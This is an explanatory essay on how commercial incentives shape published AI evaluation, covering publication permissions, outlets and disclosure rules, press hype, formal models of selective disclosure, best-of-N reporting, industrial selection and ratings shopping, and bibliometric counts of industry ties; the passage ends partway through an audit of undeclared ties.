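# How money and attention shape published AI evaluation: industry funding, media coverage and the commercial value of claims

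## How an AI result reaches the public, and who pays along the way

AI evaluation tests artificial intelligence systems to find out what they can do and what harm they can cause. Customers use the results to choose products, investors to value companies, and governments to decide what to regulate. The companies that sell the systems run many of the tests, and they often supply the money, computing power or access that outside researchers need to run the rest. Commercial interest can therefore shape what gets published even when everyone reports honestly.

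The most common evaluation tool is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare systems. A leaderboard publicly ranks systems by their benchmark scores or by users' votes. An evaluation is first-party if the system's developer runs it and third-party if an outside organisation does. Developers usually report their tests in a system card, a document released with a new model or soon after.

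A person has a conflict of interest when a financial or personal relationship could make their judgement less reliable. A researcher who owns shares in the company whose model she is testing has one even if her work is flawless. The funding effect is the tendency of sponsored studies to favour the sponsor more often than comparable independent studies do, and it shows up only across many studies. Hype is a public claim stronger than the evidence given for it at the time.

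### The experiment and the permission to publish

Suppose a company has built a model that summarises hospital notes. Its staff run the model on 500 notes from one hospital, and doctors who check the summaries find a serious error in 20 of them (4%). The company pays for the computers, the salaries and the doctors' time, and it owns the result. A university team could run the same test on a grant, but it might use computing credit that the company donated, and could use the model only on the company's terms.

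Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) write in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* that scientists at technology companies generally work under extensive non-disclosure agreements and need approval to publish. In spring 2025 the Financial Times reported that seven current and former scientists at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). An extract in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) mentions a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and researchers who often had to convince several colleagues that a paper should be published.

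The scientists also said the company held back both research that showed Google's own models performing worse and research that exposed weaknesses in the models of its competitor OpenAI, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. These are the recollections of people who talked to a newspaper, and they do not show how many papers the policy stopped.

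Third-party evaluators may also need a company's approval before they publish. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) cites two people who said that OpenAI and Anthropic had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish, for fear of losing trade secrets. By then, both companies had publicly endorsed editorial independence for such evaluators. According to Stan's *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (2026), Anthropic replied that evaluators it has worked with before decide what to publish, while it keeps a right to review and sign off on new firms' reports. OpenAI said that it did not want to approve whole reports, though it usually removes secret details.

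An outsider with a paid account can rerun a benchmark on a model that is on sale, but the company keeps its customer usage records, abandoned test runs and unreleased models private.

### The outlets

Once the team has permission to publish, it chooses an outlet, which determines who checks the work and what readers learn about its funding.

Journals have the strictest requirements. An editor sends the paper to outside referees, and the Royal Society's *Authorship and competing interests* requires authors, referees and editors to declare employment, funding, shares and fees from any organisation that may gain or lose by the publication. Springer's *Competing Interests* policy also covers shares held by a spouse or child. A disclosable tie is any funding, employment or collaboration recent enough to fall under such rules. Journal publication is also slow. The Royal Society's *Publishing times*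 gives 2025 medians for six of its journals, and the shortest was 140 days from submission to online publication, by which time a company could easily have replaced the model.

AI researchers mostly publish at conferences. The call for papers for the 2026 meeting of NeurIPS, one of the largest, set a deadline of 6 May and promised decisions on 24 September, 141 days later. Review is double-blind, so authors and reviewers do not learn each other's names. To keep authors anonymous, the NeurIPS (2026) handbook requires them to leave acknowledgements out of the submitted paper. Authors must declare their funding and competing interests for the previous 36 months, including donated hardware and cloud computing, but under NeurIPS's *Funding Transparency Statement* they do so only after the paper is accepted. This stops reviewers from favouring a paper because it comes from a famous laboratory,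 but also from reading it more sceptically because a company with a stake in the answer paid for it.

Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues (2022) found that more than a third of reviewers at two leading computer science conferences admitted to searching online for papers they were reviewing. Such searches often succeed because many authors have already posted the paper as a preprint, a version made public without waiting for peer review. NeurIPS allows preprints but asks reviewers not to search for them.

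ArXiv, the main online archive for AI preprints, is supported by the Simons Foundation, member institutions and other contributors. Authors pay nothing to post there. Volunteer moderators check that a submission is on topic and meets basic scholarly standards, but they do not referee it. A paper submitted by 14:00 New York time generally appears at 20:00. ArXiv's *Submission Guidelines* do not require authors to declare funding or competing interests.

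arXiv has tightened some of its rules. Since October 2025 it has accepted review articles and position papers in computer science only after they have passed peer review elsewhere, under the policy in *Attention Authors* (2025). Authors who post unchecked output from a language model now risk a year's suspension, as CERN Courier (2026) reported. Neither change concerns money, and an ordinary research paper from a company still needs only the moderators' consent.

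A company can also skip scholarly outlets and publish on its own blog, where it chooses the wording, the graphs and the time of release. A system card is more formal, but the developer still writes it, edits it and decides how much to include. Google, which calls its version a model card, released a six-page one for Gemini 2.5 Pro three weeks after opening a "preview" of the model to the public. Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025) quotes a letter in which the lawmakers complained that the card lacked "any substantive detail about external evaluations". Google had meanwhile said that the model beat its competitors on industry benchmarks by "meaningful margins".

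On a leaderboard, an outside operator runs the tests or collects the votes. But the operator has to cover its costs, and few people would care about a ranking without the best-known models, so it has reason to stay on good terms with their developers.

| Outlet | Who checks the result first | Typical wait | What authors must declare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journal | Editor and outside referees | 140 to 258 days to publication (Royal Society medians) | Funding, employment, shares, fees |
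| Conference | Reviewers who do not know the authors' names | 141 days to a decision (NeurIPS 2026) | Funding and competing interests, after acceptance |
| arXiv preprint | Moderators, without peer review | Hours to a few days | Nothing under the submission guidelines |
| Company blog or system card | The company's own staff | The company decides | What the company chooses, unless a law asks for more |
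| Leaderboard | The operator | Varies | Depends on the operator |

### Press and social media

A result gets most of its attention early, when it has passed the fewest checks. In the invented hospital case, the preprint reports serious errors in 4% of summaries and adds that all the notes came from one hospital. The company's blog post says that 96% of summaries were free of serious errors, and a news site runs the headline "AI ready to take over doctors' paperwork". The blog post's figure is consistent with the preprint's, but both the post and the headline omit that the notes came from a single hospital, and the headline presents a test result as a forecast about doctors' work.

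Everyone along this path gains from a striking result. The news site gains readers, and the company gains customers and perhaps investors. Reuters describes Anthropic and OpenAI as seeking trillion-dollar valuations in possible stock market listings. University researchers benefit too. For *Everyone Else Does It* (2025), Zhou, Chen and colleagues interviewed 15 people, nearly all of them academics in AI and human-computer interaction, about why they post preprints. They cited visibility among a huge number of papers, fear that a rival would publish first, and the need to build a record for jobs and promotion. One doctoral student blamed social media hype for a pace that pushes people towards "low-hanging fruit" and away from spending a year on one good problem. Fifteen interviews cannot show how common that experience is, but they suggest that the pressure doesn't come only from companies.

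Zhou and colleagues cite an estimate that about 77% of computer science preprints on arXiv later appear in a peer-reviewed outlet. But a correction made during peer review reaches readers months after the headline. Reporters could do some of the checking sooner. Bak-Coleman and colleagues see little reason why technology reporters should not routinely ask scientists whether they have taken industry money or resources.

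### Four distortions

Commercial interests can influence which questions researchers study, which results they publish, how they design tests and how they word their findings. A remedy for one of these problems may do nothing for another, so it helps to consider them separately.

The first step is choosing which questions to study. If the hospital-notes company pays for ten studies of how many minutes its model saves and none of how often the model omits a patient's drug allergy, readers will learn a lot about time savings and nothing about missed allergies, even if all ten studies are excellent. Bak-Coleman and colleagues give the real example of Coca-Cola, which extensively funded research into the link between sedentary living and obesity. The link is real, but research on it draws attention away from sugar.

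Selective disclosure means running several tests or studies and publishing only some of them. If a company tries its model in four hospitals and publishes only the two good outcomes, readers cannot know about the other two. Bak-Coleman and colleagues raise this problem in discussing a paper in which Facebook employees reported that a measure against hate speech had worked. Bak-Coleman's group knew of no paper from the company about a measure that had failed. They suspect that there were failures but cannot check. Publication venues also filter results. NeurIPS invites papers on negative results, but its handbook says the bar for them "is expected to be high".

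Companies have more room to influence results through test design than outsiders tend to suppose. The company might compare its model with doctors who get two minutes per note when they normally take ten. A reader could spot that in the methods section, but statistical thresholds are harder to judge. Researchers commonly report a p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if there were no real effect, and call a result significant when the value is below 0.05. According to Bak-Coleman and colleagues, Meta, Facebook's parent company, used a looser threshold of 0.1 in a study of the platform's benefits for well-being. A study of the 2020 US election by Meta and academics was stricter. It found a 2.6% reduction in votes for Donald Trump among people who had left the platform, with a p-value of 0.015. After the team corrected for the number of outcomes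 tested, the p-value rose to 0.076, and they reported no significant effect. The result would have counted as significant under the 0.1 threshold. Such corrections are good practice when a study measures many things, so the objection is only that harms had to meet a stricter standard than benefits. Two studies are not enough to establish whether anyone intended that.

The wording of the announcement comes last and is the easiest step to check, because the paper and the announcement are both public. If a press release says that "doctors prefer AI", for example, a reader can open the paper and find that doctors preferred the model's summary in only 55% of comparisons.

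A company can bias the public record without fraud. Suppose that twenty of its teams each compare the model with doctors on a different set of notes, and that the two are equally good. Luck alone will put the model ahead in about ten of the comparisons. If managers clear only those ten for publication, every published study will favour the model. Each published figure can be correct, because the bias comes from the missing studies. A sponsor can get a similar effect without suppressing anything, by funding researchers whose honest methods already tend to give results it likes, a process known in formal models of science as industrial selection. Bak-Coleman and colleagues stress that the mechanisms they list do not typically involve fraud or other legal violations. Their evidence comes mostly from social media companies, and it shows that these mechanisms can occur, but not how often they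 do in AI research.

### True hype and deliberate understatement

A claim is hype if it goes beyond the evidence available when it is made, even if it later proves true. Suppose a company tests its model on 30 X-rays and announces in January that the model reads X-rays better than specialists do. In December, a trial with 5,000 X-rays confirms the claim. The January announcement was still hype, because 30 X-rays were too few to support it. AI moves so fast that many overstated claims will come true within a year or two, but that does not help a customer who had to decide in January. A claim with strong evidence behind it can also turn out to be wrong without having been hype.

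Companies can also gain by saying too little. Evidence of harm can bring regulation and lawsuits, and Bak-Coleman and colleagues focus mostly on firms that play harm down. Evidence of a new ability can help competitors, which is the motive the DeepMind scientists gave for the stricter vetting. A company can also have reasons to both advertise and play down the same ability. A model that has become very good at finding security holes in software may attract customers who want to repair them and alarm governments that worry about break-ins. Its developer might advertise the skill to customers but write only of "improved coding" in the system card. A reader who discounted every company claim by the same amount would misjudge that model.

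## How honest results can add up to a biased record: formal models

Economists and philosophers of science use formal models to study how accurate results, like those of the twenty teams, can add up to a biased record. They state a few assumptions exactly and calculate what follows. A model can show that a mechanism is enough to produce a bias, how large the bias would be, and which assumptions it depends on, but not how often the mechanism operates in AI research. Most of this work concerns financial reporting, medicine and tobacco, but little of the mathematics is specific to them.

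### Silence as bad news

The earliest of these models give some reason for optimism. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines someone selling boxes of apples. Buyers can see from a box's size that it holds at most 100 apples, and they know that the seller has counted them. The seller may be vague or say nothing, but cannot lie without being caught, because anyone can count the apples after the sale. If the seller promises at least six apples, buyers conclude that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have promised seven. If the seller says nothing, they conclude that the box is empty. So any seller whose box isn't empty does best to state the exact number, even without competitors.

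Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who holds several pieces of data about a product and may conceal any of them. For example, many AI companies might have models whose scores on a safety test are spread evenly from 0 to 100. If only companies with scores above 90 publish, the silent ones average 45, so every company between 45 and 90 would look better by publishing. Once they do, the silent ones average 22.5, and companies above that level have a reason to publish too. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until practically every company has published.

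The argument holds only if the audience is very well informed. Milgrom points out that the buyer must be able to tell when the seller is withholding information, which amounts to checking the statement "I have reported everything I know". That is reasonable for a box of apples, which always contains some number of them, but a company that reports no result for a particular test may never have run it.

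Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information even when releasing it would not affect the firm's future earnings. One answer, which Smith explains in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, is that outsiders do not know whether the manager has any information. A manager who knows nothing cannot prove it, so a manager with bad news can pass for one with no news.

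Suppose scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and 25% of the companies never ran the test. Readers know that percentage but not which companies it covers, so they assume a silent company's model is as good as the average for all silent companies. A company that ran the test publishes if its score is above that average, which works out to 33.3. Out of 100 companies, 25 never ran the test, and their models would have averaged 50. Of the 75 that did, a third (another 25) scored below 33.3, with an average of 16.7. The 50 silent companies together average 33.3, so a company that scored 32 gains by hiding the result and one that scored 35 gains by publishing it.

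Half of the silent companies in this example are hiding a bad result. The score below which companies stay silent falls to 24 if only 10% of companies never ran the test, and rises to 41 if half never ran it. Readers correctly estimate the average score of the silent companies' models, but they cannot tell a model that scored 2 from an untested one that would have scored 80.

Readers of AI evaluations are worse off than the readers in this model, because they seldom know what share of possible tests a developer has run. When a system card contains nothing about dangerous medical advice, the company may have skipped that test, or run it and disliked the result. Preregistration, which means publicly recording a study's plan before the results are known, would help because readers would know to expect a result and would again have reason to be suspicious if none appeared.

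Unravelling can also stop if publishing harms the company, for example by giving useful details to competitors. If the harm is equivalent to 10 points, companies with scores below 20 stay silent even when everyone knows that they ran the test. Unravelling can also stop if some of the audience don't realise that there is anything to ask about. *Information Disclosure and Consumer Awareness* (Li, Peitz and Zhao, 2014) shows that a monopolist is less likely to disclose an undesirable feature when a larger share of consumers are unaware that it could exist.

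The same theory can explain why a company might understate its results. Smith describes models in which good news about a market attracts new competitors, so an established firm may prefer to withhold it. Smith also cites research finding that managers release more bad news than the standard models can explain. They may want a reputation for candour, or fear lawsuits if they stay silent.

### The best of several attempts

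Milgrom also considered a buyer who has time to examine only a few of the seller's many pieces of data. The seller shows the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one shown. The buyer is not misled, because they know how many pieces exist.

Readers of a benchmark score often don't know how many versions of a system the company tested. In best-of-N reporting, a company tests N versions and publishes only the highest score. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, counted 27 versions that Meta tested privately on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard in the run-up to its Llama 4 release.

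Assume all N versions are equally good, with a true score of 60. Each test has some measurement error from sources such as the choice of questions and the mood of the people judging the answers. The errors are independent and normally distributed (a bell curve), with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10 points, so about two thirds of the scores fall between 50 and 70.

With two versions, the higher score equals the average of the two scores plus half the gap between them. The expected average is 60. The difference between two independent errors has a standard deviation of 10 × √2, or 14.1 points. The average size of a normally distributed difference is about 0.8 times its standard deviation, so the average gap is 11.3 points. Half of that is 5.6, so the company can expect to publish a score of about 66 for a system whose true score is 60.

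For larger N, write each score as μ + σZ, where μ is the true score, σ is the standard deviation of the error and Z is a random draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest of N draws is below some value z only if all of them are, which happens with probability Φ(z)^N, where Φ(z) is the probability that a single draw is below z. The expected value of the highest draw follows from this distribution:

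e(N) = ∫ z · N · φ(z) · Φ(z)^(N−1) dz

Here φ is the bell curve itself, and the integral runs over all values of z. The expected published score is μ + σ · e(N), where e(N) is 0.56 for two versions, 1.54 for ten and 2.00 for 27. With an error of 10 points, the expected gains are about 6, 15 and 20 points. The gain grows more and more slowly as N increases, reaching only 25 points at 100 versions.

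Extra attempts also affect who is likely to come first. Suppose ten companies have equally good systems, and one tests ten versions while the other nine test one each. Each of the 19 scores is equally likely to be the highest, so the company with ten versions has a 10 in 19 chance (53%) of taking first place, and each of the others has a chance of about 5%.

These figures depend heavily on the assumptions. Luck adds less to the best score when the test is more precise. If the error is 2 points instead of 10, testing ten versions adds only 3 points. The gain also shrinks if the errors are correlated, for example because all the versions answer the same unusually easy questions. If the versions differ in true quality, choosing the best score partly means choosing the best system, which is what a developer should do. If true quality varies between versions as much as the error does, with a standard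 deviation of 10 points for each, the highest-scoring of ten versions will score about 22 points above the average, and about 11 of those points will reflect higher true quality.

A company can remove the luck by using one test to choose the version and reporting that version's score on a fresh test. A reader can also correct for the luck, but needs to know N and the size of the error as well as the winning score.

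Even without private testing, a customer who buys the top-ranked system should expect some disappointment. Milgrom proves a similar result for auctions, known as the winner's curse, in which the winning bidder has usually overestimated the value of the prize.

### Funding researchers who already agree

Selective disclosure and best-of-N reporting both require someone to leave results out, but industrial selection can bias a field even if every researcher publishes everything. Holman and Bruner developed the idea in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (2017), drawing on a medical disaster. In the late 1970s, cardiologists disagreed about how to test drugs against irregular heartbeats. A group around the Harvard professor Bernard Lown measured whether patients survived, which took years. Others measured whether the irregular beats stopped, which took days or weeks and made the drugs look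 effective.

Drug companies funded the researchers who used the faster method, and those researchers could honestly say that they had held their views before they took the money. They published prolifically, wrote textbooks and sat on advisory panels of the US Food and Drug Administration, and their method became the standard. When one of them, Robert Winkle, found a potentially deadly side effect and began testing more rigorously, the companies cancelled his contracts. A large randomised trial later showed that the drugs increased deaths. Estimates of the total number of deaths from the drugs run to tens or even hundreds of thousands.

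Suppose an AI product causes a certain harm, and 100 laboratories study whether it does. Half follow users for a long time and detect the harm in 80% of their studies. The other half run short experiments, a legitimate method that detects the harm only 30% of the time. If every laboratory publishes one study, 40 studies from the first half and 15 from the second will find the harm, or 55% of those published.

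Now the company gives the short-experiment laboratories enough money to triple their output. They publish 150 studies, of which 45 find the harm. The other laboratories still publish 50, of which 40 find it. The share of studies that find the harm falls to 85 out of 200, or 42.5%.

The gap widens with the next generation of researchers. If new laboratories adopt their methods from existing ones in proportion to output, 75 of the next 100 will run short experiments. If the company again triples their output, those 75 publish 225 studies and the other 25 laboratories publish 25. The harm now appears in only 35% of the 250 studies. Most studies had found it before, and the share fell although nobody changed a method, hid a study or misreported a number.

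In Holman and Bruner's computer simulation, twenty researchers choose between two treatments, one of which works 50% of the time and the other 45%. Each researcher's methods make the treatments look somewhat better or worse than they are. The researchers learn from their own results and from those of their colleagues. Occasionally a researcher leaves, and the replacement copies the methods of one who remains. Productive researchers are more likely to be copied. A company funds anyone whose methods favor the inferior treatment by more than a set amount. The more money it hands out, the less often the community settles on the better treatment.

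Public funding can make the bias worse if it goes to the most productive researchers. When the public agency in Holman and Bruner's simulation funded researchers this way, it rewarded those whom the company had already made productive. In the laboratory example, suppose that a public funder can pay for 100 more studies. If it gives them all to the busiest laboratories, the share of studies that find the harm drops from 35% to about 34%. If it ignores the work that the company paid for, all the laboratories look equally productive, and giving each of them one study raises the share to 37%. Holman and Bruner's simulated agency also did better when it ignored company-funded work.

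Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2023), in *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias*, object that the company in this simulation knows in advance how biased each researcher's methods are, as no real company could. In their version, with 100 scientists, the company has to learn this from the results of the studies it funds. They had expected this change to weaken the effect, but the company could still prevent agreement on the truth, and with enough variety in methods it could turn the community towards the false conclusion. Adding a funder that chose projects at random made this harder. They also doubt that a real agency could ignore company-funded work, because researchers' disclosures are too unreliable to identify it.

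Industrial selection works only if laboratories use different methods. If every laboratory in the example detected the harm 55% of the time, the company's funding choices would not change the share of studies that detect it. The example also gives every study equal weight. A reviewer who asked why the short experiments so often found nothing could discover the difference in methods, and one decisive study can overturn a consensus, as the randomised trial did for the heart drugs. But when a technology changes quickly, a slow study may finish only after the product has left the market.

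### Passing on other people's results

A company does not have to fund research if independent scientists already produce enough favourable results for it to publicise. In *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018) call this strategy selective sharing and base their model of it on the tobacco industry's publicity campaigns. In 1954 an industry committee sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers a pamphlet that emphasised favourable research.

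In the model, honest scientists compare a familiar treatment that works half the time with a new one that is slightly better. Policymakers start out sceptical of the new treatment. They hear directly from some of the scientists, and also from a propagandist who passes on only the genuine studies in which the new treatment did badly. Across a wide range of settings, the scientists became more than 99% confident that the new treatment was better, while the policymakers moved towards near certainty that it was not.

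The propagandist depends on results that are misleading by chance, which are more common in small studies. If the new treatment really works 55% of the time, about 26% of studies with 10 patients will show it working less than half the time. With 100 patients the figure is about 13%, and with 1,000 it is below 0.1%. Dividing 1,000 patients among 100 small studies will therefore produce about 26 misleading studies, while putting them all into one study will almost certainly produce none.

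A propagandist can also run studies and publish only the misleading ones, which Weatherall and colleagues call biased production. This, too, works better with small studies. In the extreme case, someone could run 1,000 studies of one patient each and publish only the failures, about 450 of them. But running studies costs money, and readers may distrust research that a company paid for. Weatherall and colleagues conclude that selectively sharing other people's results is often more effective, especially in a large field with small studies. Adding scientists always helps policymakers against biased production but can harm them under selective sharing, because the propagandist has more results to choose from while policymakers still listen to only a few scientists.

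Journalists can have a similar effect without meaning to. In another version of the model, a journalist reports one study from each side in every round for balance. The policymakers still move towards the truth, but more slowly than when the journalist picks two studies at random.

The propagandist loses influence when effects are large, studies are big or policymakers hear from many scientists. The model's policymakers update correctly on each study but don't account for someone having selected it, whereas Grossman's buyers assume the worst about everything they haven't seen. Real readers probably fall somewhere in between. Weatherall and colleagues suggest that policymakers could learn to discount filtered evidence, but warn that some sensible-looking ways of doing so lead to lasting disagreement.

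### When the company pays the rater

A company that hires an outside evaluator no longer grades its own work, but the results may still be biased because the company pays the evaluator. This arrangement is called issuer-pays, and most of the theory about it comes from credit ratings, where borrowers pay agencies to judge how likely the borrowers are to repay.

Skreta and Veldkamp (2009), in *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity*, assume that every rating agency is honest and that its ratings contain errors but are right on average. The borrower can obtain several ratings and publish only the most favourable, a practice called ratings shopping. This is best-of-N reporting, except that the selection is among raters rather than versions of a model. If an AI system deserves a score of 60 and each evaluator's error has a standard deviation of 10 points, a company that publishes only the highest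 score it receives can expect about 66 with two evaluators and 68 with three.

Shopping for ratings helps a borrower only if the raters disagree. They give nearly the same answer for a simple asset, so a second opinion isn't worth its fee. They disagree more about complex assets, which leads to more shopping. Skreta and Veldkamp conclude that competition among agencies makes the problem worse, because it gives the borrower more ratings to choose from. General-purpose AI systems are hard to evaluate, so the theory would predict a strong temptation to shop for evaluators. A company that can stop an evaluator from publishing can shop even after seeing the report, which is one reason evaluators' contracts matter. The bias disappears if the company has to publish every rating it commissions, and buyers who know how many it commissioned can correct for the bias.

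*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2012) drops the assumption that raters are honest. In the model, agencies can understate risk to win business, borrowers can buy only the most favourable ratings, and some investors take ratings at face value. The prospect of losing future business if investors found out restrains agencies from understating risk.

Simple arithmetic shows when the risk of losing future business keeps an evaluator honest. Suppose an evaluator can earn an extra $1 million in fees for a favourable report that the evidence does not support. The chance of exposure is 10%, and exposure would cost it $20 million in future profits. The expected loss is $2 million, so the evaluator does better by being honest. If two competitors enter and the three share the market equally, each has only about $6.7 million to lose. The expected loss drops to $0.67 million, and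 the dishonest report becomes profitable unless competition has also pushed down the extra fee. A lone evaluator with $20 million at stake would also gain by being dishonest if the chance of exposure fell to 4% because the company replaced its model before anyone noticed the problem. Its expected loss would then be $0.8 million.

Reputation therefore does most to keep raters honest when mistakes come to light quickly, clients value credibility and the rater has much future business to lose. Bolton and colleagues find that inflated ratings are more likely in booms and when more investors are trusting. They also find that competition can do harm by making it easier to shop for favorable ratings. An evaluator that is paid the same fee whatever it finds has less reason to flatter the client, but it may still want repeat business.

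### Telling the mechanisms apart

Each mechanism would leave different traces in the data.

| Mechanism | What the data should show | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Selective disclosure | Hidden results that later come to light are worse than published ones. Companies publish more poor results once outsiders know which tests they ran. | Hidden and published results look alike. |
| Best-of-N reporting | Scores fall when someone retests the published version, and fall further if the company tried more versions or the test was less precise. | Retests give the published score on average. |
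| Industrial selection | Researchers used their methods before the company funded them. Studies with the same method agree whoever paid, and the funded methods spread. | Researchers change their methods or findings after taking the money. |
| Selective sharing | The studies a company promotes are more favourable than the whole literature, especially where studies are small. | The promoted studies are typical of the literature. |
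| Ratings shopping | Ratings that a company bought but did not publish are lower than the published ones, especially where raters disagree. | Companies publish every rating they buy. |
| Inflated ratings | A rater gives its paying clients higher scores than it gives equally good systems whose developers do not pay. | Paying and non-paying developers get the same scores for equal quality. |

A simple comparison of sponsored and independent studies cannot separate these explanations, because several predict that sponsored studies will look better. Researchers need to find the unpublished results or compare studies that differ in little except who paid. They can make that comparison with psychiatric drugs, because many researchers have run similar trials of the same drugs. Oostrom compared trials that differed only in their funding and attributed most of the sponsors' advantage to publication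 bias, Drug Discovery News reported. Oostrom could not rule out that some of the rest came from manipulated results.

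## Counting industry ties and checking whether they are declared

In the models above, a company can skew a field by paying for part of it. How far that applies to AI depends partly on how many AI researchers work for, or take money from, the companies whose products they study. Bibliometric studies, which look for patterns in large collections of papers, give rough estimates. But they define a tie in different ways, and two of their estimates for much the same literature differ by a factor of about three.

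### Professors, models and graduates

Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) made an early attempt to count industry ties in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, which compares technology companies' funding of academics with the tobacco industry's. They examined the careers of computer science professors at four leading North American universities. According to *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025), a large majority had at some point worked for a big technology company or received money or an award from one.

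"At some point" is broad enough to cover both a professor who held a Google fellowship as a student fifteen years ago and one whose laboratory Google funds now. The figure is therefore a fair measure of how normal such ties have become, but a poor measure of how many professors depend on the companies today.

*The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* (Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, 2023) shows that companies contribute more than money to the field. Companies built 11% of the largest AI models in 2010 and 96% in 2021. A company, alone or with a university, had the best model on leading benchmarks 62% of the time before 2017 and 91% of the time from 2020. The share of new AI PhDs who went into industry rose from about 21% in 2004 to almost 70% in 2020.

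These figures may matter more for evaluation than grants do. When companies own nearly every large model, almost any university test of one depends on a company's terms. A doctoral student who hopes to work at one of the laboratories also has a reason not to embarrass it, even though she has no tie that anyone could count.

Established researchers also move to industry. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) cites an earlier bibliometric study in which a quarter of the AI researchers at five top-ranked institutions did so.

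### Company authors and company grants

The simplest way to find industry ties is to look at the affiliations under a paper's title. Bosten and Kleinberg (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, did this for natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. They downloaded nearly everything the field's main association, the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), had published since 2000, and used a program to sort the authors' affiliations by brand names and abbreviations such as "Ltd" and "GmbH".

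Of 58,687 papers, 16,226 (27.65%) had at least one author from a company. The share stayed below a quarter from 2002 to 2018, peaked at 36% in 2022 and was still above a third in 2024. Only about a tenth of these papers came from companies alone, so most of the growth reflects company staff writing with academics. Company authors are most common at the most prestigious conferences. They contributed to 35% of papers at EMNLP and 32% at the ACL's main conference, compared with 18% at workshops. Bosten and Kleinberg cannot tell whether this is because papers with company authors are better, because companies prefer those conferences, or both.

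They count any company affiliation as a conflict of interest, whatever the paper is about. A Google employee who writes about the grammar of a rare language is therefore counted, while a professor who uses a Google grant to test Google's model is not. The ties they count are also already public, so the figure measures how much companies take part in the field, not how much anyone conceals.

Gnewuch and Ruas looked for professors with company grants by searching the acknowledgements of 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 1998 and 2022. The share of industry-funded papers rose from 0.6% in 1998 to 4% in 2016 and 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. NeurIPS is missing because their database did not cover it. Among NLP papers, 11% were industry-funded between 2018 and 2022, while a quarter to a third of the papers in Bosten and Kleinberg's collection had a company author in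 those years.

Most of that gap probably comes from the definitions. Company employees have little reason to acknowledge their own employer as a funder. Authors also forget to mention funding, or leave out help such as free computing power and early access to a model. Gnewuch and Ruas therefore treat their numbers as a lower bound. They suspect that the fall after 2020 is partly because companies now release important work on their own websites, as OpenAI did with its GPT-4 report. If so, a count of conference papers could fall even if the companies' influence grew.

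Industry-funded papers had a median of 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with public or non-profit funding and 10 for papers with no declared funding. However, the correlation between funding source and citations was 0.133, so funding source explains less than 2% of the variation in citations between papers.

Some of the study's other results are weaker than they look. According to its abstract, 12% of industry-funded papers had high citation rates, against 4% of those with other funding and 2% of the rest. These percentages appear to come from dividing each group's h-index by its number of papers. A group has an h-index of 10 if ten of its papers have at least ten citations each. Ten papers with ten citations each and twenty such papers would both have an h-index of 10, so the smaller group would get twice the percentage. The calculation therefore favours small groups, and industry-funded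 papers are by far the smallest group.

The study's title also calls industry-funded work more insular. Industry-funded papers cited each other about 2 percentage points more than other papers cited them on average, but the equivalent gaps for publicly funded and unfunded papers were larger. The title's third claim is that industry-funded papers cite more recent work. The papers they cited were 4.79 years old on average, about three months newer than those cited by unfunded papers (5.03 years).

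The gap in median citations is large enough to take seriously, but it has several possible causes. Companies fund widely used tools, such as Meta's software library PyTorch, and users who write papers may cite them. Companies also recruit people who are already well known. Neither cause would mean that the papers are biased, but if they were, the citation gap suggests the bias would reach more readers than a count of papers implies.

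### How academics deal with companies

Berman, Williams and Cohen (2025), in *A Study of Industry Influence in the Field of AI Research*, asked academics about their industry ties in 90 interviews with members of university AI research networks. Much of the encouragement for these ties came from national funding agencies and university leaders, who gave researchers incentives to attract company investment and helped them do it. The academics used companies' interest to pursue their own projects, but at times put their own goals second to the companies'.

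Berman and colleagues also found that academics had adopted some of the companies' commercial thinking and favoured results that would generalise and scale, meaning methods that can move from one application to many others. A hospital might learn more from a slow study of how one model fails on its own wards, but such a study is less attractive by this standard because it is harder to reuse elsewhere.

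This kind of influence would not appear in any list of grants, since a researcher can adopt the preference without taking company money. Interviews are good at finding such effects but poor at measuring them, because people may not notice that their priorities have shifted, or may have held the same priorities all along.

### An audit of undeclared ties

The bibliometric studies above count ties that authors put in print. Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026), in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, searched for ties that authors had left out. They studied social media research, so their percentages are not estimates for AI. But three of the four companies they examined (Meta, Google and Microsoft) are also major AI developers, and researchers could apply the same method to AI papers.

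The team collected 295 articles about social media from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* (the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences) and four of their sister journals. For each of the 1,210 authors, they searched public records for years when that person had worked for Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, received funding from them or published with their employees. They applied each journal's own declaration period and counted an article if at least one author had a disclosable tie.

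Company employees co-wrote 8% of the articles, and 13% included an explicit declaration of competing interests. A careful reader who also checked affiliations, funding statements and acknowledgements could have found a tie in 20%. The public records showed a tie for 49%, give or take about six points. So roughly 145 articles had a tie, but only about 59 of them contained any sign of it. Of the 227 articles whose authors stated that they had no competing interests, 42% had a tie.

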